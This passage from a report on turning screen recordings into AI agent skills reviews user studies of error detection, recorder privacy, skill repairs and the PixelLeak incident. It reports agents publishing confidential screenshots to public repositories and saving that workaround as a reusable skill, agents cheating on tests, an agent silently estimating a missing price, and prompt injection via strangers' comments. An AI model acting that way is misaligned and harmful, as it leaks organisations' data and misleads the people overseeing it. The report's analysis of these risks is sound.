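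A second demonstration helps most when it differs from the first in the right way, but people find such contrasts hard to invent. In *The Usability of Pragmatic Communication in Regular Expression Synthesis* (2023), participants taught a program to recognise patterns in text and found it mentally demanding to think of examples that the pattern should reject. They did just as well without such examples when the program assumed that they had chosen their other examples to be informative. The same assumption can help an agent work out how to set the priority if the developer deliberately uses a P0 bug in the demonstration.

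A developer can edit a skill instead of giving another example. In *Programming Not Only by Example* (2017), programmers strongly preferred marking parts of a generated program as good or bad to giving examples, and they did it much faster. Deleting "P2" from a skill is similarly quick once the developer knows it is wrong.

Experience with workflow tools affects whether people want to edit a diagram of an agent's steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, had 20 regular users of AI agents adapt completed tasks to new cases, either by editing such a diagram or by writing a new prompt with the old one available. Participants succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 13 of 23 with a prompt, a difference that could easily be chance. Six of the seven people who had recently used workflow tools preferred the diagram, but only three of the other 13 did. A skill written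 as ordinary text may be less intimidating than a diagram.

### Do people notice the errors?

There appears to be no study in which people recorded a workflow, received a skill with a known error and tried to find it. The closest evidence comes from people judging an agent's completed runs.

In the same study by Wu and colleagues, participants reviewed a run before adapting it. They always had the prompt, a progress list and the output, and in half the sessions they also had a diagram of what the agent did. Every run contained an error. Participants correctly judged that the task had failed in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it.

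| Error in the run | Noticed without diagram | Noticed with diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Sent two groups of articles to each other's destinations | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Never saved non-fiction books to their own sheet | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Didn't filter out customer reviews that were already saved | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Treated a fictional place on a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The diagram helped most when an error changed the diagram's shape. A wrong priority is more like the fictional place, because the step looks normal and only its content is wrong. Few people noticed the missing filter, even with the diagram, and the bug skill's missing search for duplicates is a similar error.

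A missing security exception may be harder to notice than the missing sheet, because participants had a description of the task to compare with the diagram, whereas a developer may have no list of exceptions. Every run was also faulty, so someone who rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The study therefore can't show whether participants judged the runs better or were just more suspicious.

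A procedure that looks sensible can also make people too trusting. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In one task, an agent compared the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. In six of 12 completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three people noticed. In the next study, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

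The researchers then designed a display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. People judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new display and 3.64 without it. The display put a green tick beside a requirement whenever the agent's record listed it as met, even if it wasn't. A completion check that wrongly expects P2 could mislead people in the same way.

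Asking reviewers to think harder has had mixed results. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, asked 214 people to review AI-written plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both kinds and some neither. The assumptions-only group accepted the fewest faulty drafts and the what-if-only group accepted the most, but neither differed significantly from the group that got no questions. The study's adjusted accuracy figures also rank the four groups in the opposite order, so this is weak support for adding such questions to a skill's review screen.

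These experiments may overestimate how carefully people review skills at work. Most sessions lasted about an hour or 90 minutes, and researchers asked the participants to look for mistakes. Several people in the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues said they wouldn't check so thoroughly in everyday life. A short session can't show whether someone still reads the reports after a skill has worked 50 times, or remembers to update it when the team's rules change. On the other hand, participants mostly judged unfamiliar tasks, and a developer knows their own workflow much better.

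Comparing sources was the most useful habit in the study by Wu and colleagues. People who checked the output and the diagram, and also compared them with each other or with the prompt, were right in 11 of 13 sessions. Those who looked at both without comparing them were right in four of eight. The researchers didn't assign people to these approaches, so those who compared sources may have been better at the task anyway. When reviewing a skill, the choice of source still matters. Comparing the skill with the recording won't expose the priority error, because both contain P2. Last month's reports might show other priorities, and the team's security policy should show which bugs don't belong in the public tracker.

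## Reports from deployed use

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a failure rate in its guide to recording a skill. We know about ordinary use from the advice in those guides, users' accounts and incident reports. These sources can show that a problem occurs but not how often.

### What recordings capture and keep

Claude's recorder captures everything on the screen throughout the session, along with anything the user says while the microphone is on. Anthropic warns users not to type passwords or display private conversations, and to close anything they don't want captured. Under its August 2026 terms, Anthropic doesn't retain the video or audio, but a set of screenshots stays in the Cowork task until the user deletes the task. The skill is separate from the task, so if a customer's name on the screen ends up in the skill's instructions, deleting the task presumably won't remove it, and colleagues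 who have a copy of the skill will have the name too.

OpenAI says its recorder observes the actions and window content needed to learn the workflow. It advises people to use realistic inputs but avoid secrets and sensitive data. Doing both can be difficult because realistic inputs in a bug tracker or an expense system are often sensitive. The developer could avoid this problem by recording in a test copy of the tracker, with an invented failure.

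OpenAI's guide from June doesn't specify how long it keeps a recording. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* covers regular chats, which stay in the account until the user deletes them or a workspace policy removes them, but it refers Work and Codex users elsewhere. Vaughan (2026), in *MCP as Observation Layer*, gives more detail, based partly on another developer's blog post. According to Vaughan, the recorder writes each action to a file on the Mac, with the time, app, window and text of the control, and nothing automatically removes passwords or personal data. Vaughan also reports a 30-minute limit, whereas OpenAI's guide says recording continues until the user stops it. I would treat these details as unconfirmed, but they are a good reason to check for leftover files.

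OpenAI is more specific about Computer History, its optional log of everyday Mac activity. According to Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity*, the feature deletes its raw files after 48 hours but keeps unencrypted summaries until someone deletes them. The same terms may not apply to the recorder.

OpenAI lets administrators turn off individual Codex features for the people they manage, and Computer Use and browser use have separate settings. But the screen recorder shares its setting with Computer Use, so `computer_use = false` disables both. A company therefore can't use this setting to stop employees from recording their screens while still letting agents operate apps.

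Anthropic doesn't offer its recorder to Enterprise customers, but their employees can still record their screens with other software and give the video to a model. Lauren Eve Cantor suggests this in Verses Over Variables' *How to create skills using screen recordings*. The employee then has a full video to store safely or delete.

Recordings can include people who never agreed to be in them, such as a customer named in a bug report or a colleague whose message pops up on screen. Cantor worked in a live database while filming, and the video captured every record that scrolled past. Neither company's recording guide asks users to get other people's consent, but for Computer History, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* advises users to pause collection during communications unless the people involved have agreed. Kaspersky's *Dear diary* gives a reason to do so: the people at the other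 end don't know that a copy exists, and the copy can remain after a self-destructing chat is deleted. Claude's recorder, unlike Computer History, stores screenshots, so it could also preserve a message that was supposed to disappear.

### Advice that points to weaknesses

Vendors' advice is also evidence of what goes wrong, since vendors have little reason to warn people about problems they don't expect. OpenAI recommends choosing a workflow with stable steps and clear success criteria, and keeping the demonstration short and complete. It also asks users to name the varying inputs beforehand and add hidden preferences and decision points afterwards. In effect, users must separate the parameters from the fixed values themselves, because the recording doesn't show which are which.

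OpenAI also tells people to stop recording when the workflow is complete rather than continue into unrelated cleanup. Suppose the developer saves the bug report and then closes three old ones before stopping the recording. The recording fits both "file a report" and "file a report and close the three oldest". A person watching would probably guess that closing the old reports was just tidying up. The advice suggests that OpenAI doesn't expect Codex to guess this reliably.

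A short recording has no room for exceptions. If a workflow branches, Cantor recommends recording it twice, once for each branch.

None of this shows how common the problems are. OpenAI published its advice at about the time it released the recorder, before many people outside the company could have used it. Some of the warnings may come from failures in testing, and others may just be precautions.

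### Skills that needed repair

Cantor gives the most detailed account of a repair, though it involved neither company's recorder. In May, before either recorder was available, Cantor used QuickTime, a standard Mac video program, to record 13 minutes of work on publishing an event with three ticket tiers. The video yielded a ten-section document, which became the basis for a written procedure and then a skill. The document presented that event's exact prices as policy.

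This is the same mistake as giving every bug P2. Cantor fixed it by making the skill prompt for the event, location and pricing at the start of every run. Cantor also recommends treating every specific value in a new skill as suspect and testing the skill on a case that wasn't recorded.

The document also advised skipping paid tickets for free events, although Cantor had never shown the model a free event. The advice seems reasonable, but it appeared alongside steps from the video, and someone who hadn't seen the video couldn't have told which was which. A model that fills gaps like this might correctly add that security holes should stay private, but it could also add a bad rule, worded just as confidently.

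The strongest parts of the document came from Cantor's narration. They covered the inputs needed before starting and the checklist to use before publishing, neither of which appeared on screen. This is one person's judgement of one recording, but it supports the use of narration more directly than the user studies do.

Cantor also objects that people who record a task, unlike those who write instructions by hand, can skip working out which of their steps are rules and which are only habits. Cantor adds that correcting a wrong draft can take as long as writing a good one, but still found recording worthwhile both times.

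AI Business Insights' *Claude watches you work now* reports second-hand on three tests by an unnamed YouTube creator, this time with Claude's own recorder. In the first, the creator copied details from receipts into an expense report while explaining the rules aloud. The recording had 65 steps, but the skill still had trouble with a receipt that had no total, because the recording hadn't included a receipt like that. In the second, Claude filled in a weekly report and correctly ignored unrelated files in the same folder. In the third, the creator deliberately rushed through a demonstration of about 30 seconds, setting up a folder, a document and a welcome email for a new client. Claude got the folder, document and email right.

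The creator concluded that one demonstration is not enough and recommended several, including unusual cases. However, the rushed recording worked and the careful one left a gap. How carefully someone records a demonstration may therefore matter less than whether the next case resembles it, though three tests are too few to settle this.

Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide tried OpenAI's recorder and described no failures, but she built precautions into her sample prompts. Her prompt for teaching ChatGPT to create a project ticket, a task very similar to the bug report, has it show the finished ticket for approval before creating it. A developer who keeps reading the tickets could then correct a wrong priority every time. Caswell also keeps the first few replays small when she teaches ChatGPT to sort files, since a misplaced file is harder to fix than a wrong entry in a form.

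The launch thread for the recorder on OpenAI's forum had only a handful of comments by November, and none reported a failure. I think this is weak evidence of reliability, because people tend to write about a new feature within days or weeks of trying it, when the software is still the same as in the recording. Their comments wouldn't cover a skill that failed three months later because someone had redesigned the bug tracker.

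### PixelLeak

A skill that came from agents' own work, rather than from a user's demonstration, also played a part in a much larger incident. In September 2026, the security company Glow reported finding more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, posted by developers at over 300 organisations. Glow's *PixelLeak* describes billing records, unreleased features and a screen for withdrawing a named client's money.

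In the cases that Glow investigated, a developer asked an agent to change how a program looked and to provide screenshots for the pull request, the page where colleagues review a proposed change. People can attach images to that page in a browser, but the agents worked from the command line, where GitHub's tool could not attach them. Some agents therefore created a public repository for the screenshots and linked to them, which let the reviewers see the images but also made them visible to anyone else.

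Glow reproduced this with Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, by asking it to change the header colour in a private version of Minesweeper. The agent reasoned that images in a private repository would appear broken to reviewers, and that only one file could go into the project. It decided that a new public repository was the only way to meet both requirements. Glow gives one example and no count of attempts, so we don't know how often the agent would do this. This resembles Vaid's experiments, in which agents cheated when they couldn't pass a test honestly. In both cases, the agent could have stopped and explained the problem.

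At one software vendor, agents working for several engineers began using the workaround to publish screenshots in early July. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved it as a skill to use on every development ticket. They used it to upload over a thousand screenshots and recordings, along with summaries of features weeks or months from release. If these are part of Glow's total, the other organisations averaged about 40 images each. The vendor's count may be higher simply because more of its developers used agents. But once the workaround is saved as a skill, later agents can use it without having to discover it or consider whether it is a good idea.

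A check that only tested whether the task was completed could easily have passed this skill, because the reviewers did get their screenshots. To catch the problem, the check would also have had to test whether anyone else could see the screenshots.

The skill could also have stayed in use after the problem it solved was gone. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントがスクショ1万3000枚を公開リポジトリにアップロード* (2026) reports that GitHub added a file-attachment option to its command-line tool on 1 September. The option requires permission to change the repository and doesn't work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run themselves. An agent following the July skill might keep using a public repository even where the new option was available, much as the agents in *Experience Rot* kept using an outdated field.

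A recorded skill could lead an agent to make the same mistake. For example, a developer might record themselves attaching a screenshot to a report in the browser. If the agent later filed a report from the command line, where that method doesn't work, it would have to find another way to attach the image, and the recording would not show which ways were acceptable. No PixelLeak case is known to have started this way, but it would be sensible to add an instruction to the skill such as "never put screenshots in a public repository".

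The leaks were hard for companies to find. In 93% of cases, the images were in a repository an employee had created under their own username, so checking the company's GitHub pages would have missed them. Glow also warns that images attached to a software release don't appear in the ordinary list of files, and that many scanners read text but not pictures. It recommends checking the accounts of former employees too.

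Glow has a commercial interest in this story because it sells security for employees' computers, which is where the agents that leaked the images were running. It hasn't published how it found or counted the images, and it isn't known whether outsiders downloaded any. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *AI agents inadvertently leak 13,000+ internal screenshots from 300 organizations* both rely on Glow's report, so they don't independently confirm its figures.

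It is also unclear whether agents chose the method in every case. About a third of the affected organisations had developers running gitshot, an open-source tool that publishes screenshots for code reviews. Glow reports that agents found this tool on their own at several large organisations. Elsewhere, some developers may have installed it themselves without realising the images would be public. Nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled safely over the same period, so the 13,000 images don't give a failure rate.

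### Text from strangers

A recording can also capture text that the user didn't write. If the bug tracker is open to the public, the developer may scroll past a stranger's comment on the way to the form. The model that writes the skill has to learn from the developer's actions and treat the comment as incidental. An attacker could word a comment so that the model mistakes it for an instruction, which security researchers call prompt injection. In an ordinary session, the damage might end when the session does, but an instruction saved in a skill could affect every later use, even after someone had deleted the comment.

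OpenAI acknowledges a similar risk for Computer History. In a warning quoted by Help Net Security, it gives the example of a user visiting a website with malicious instructions that ChatGPT or Codex might then follow. Computer History and the recorder both send text from whatever the user has open to a model, though the warning isn't about the recorder.

Neither company's recording guide describes a real case of a stranger's text reaching a skill through a recording, nor do the accounts by Cantor, Caswell and AI Business Insights. This is limited reassurance, because the recorders are less than six months old and a user who didn't read the finished skill closely might never notice an added step.

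The developer can reduce the risk by closing unrelated pages before recording and then checking the skill for any step they neither performed nor described. Evidence citations like those in Zep's system would help, because the developer could see whether a step came from a click or from text on a page. Malicious skills in public registries pose a different risk, because the user installs instructions that someone else wrote. Anthropic advises people to review any skill they download before enabling it.
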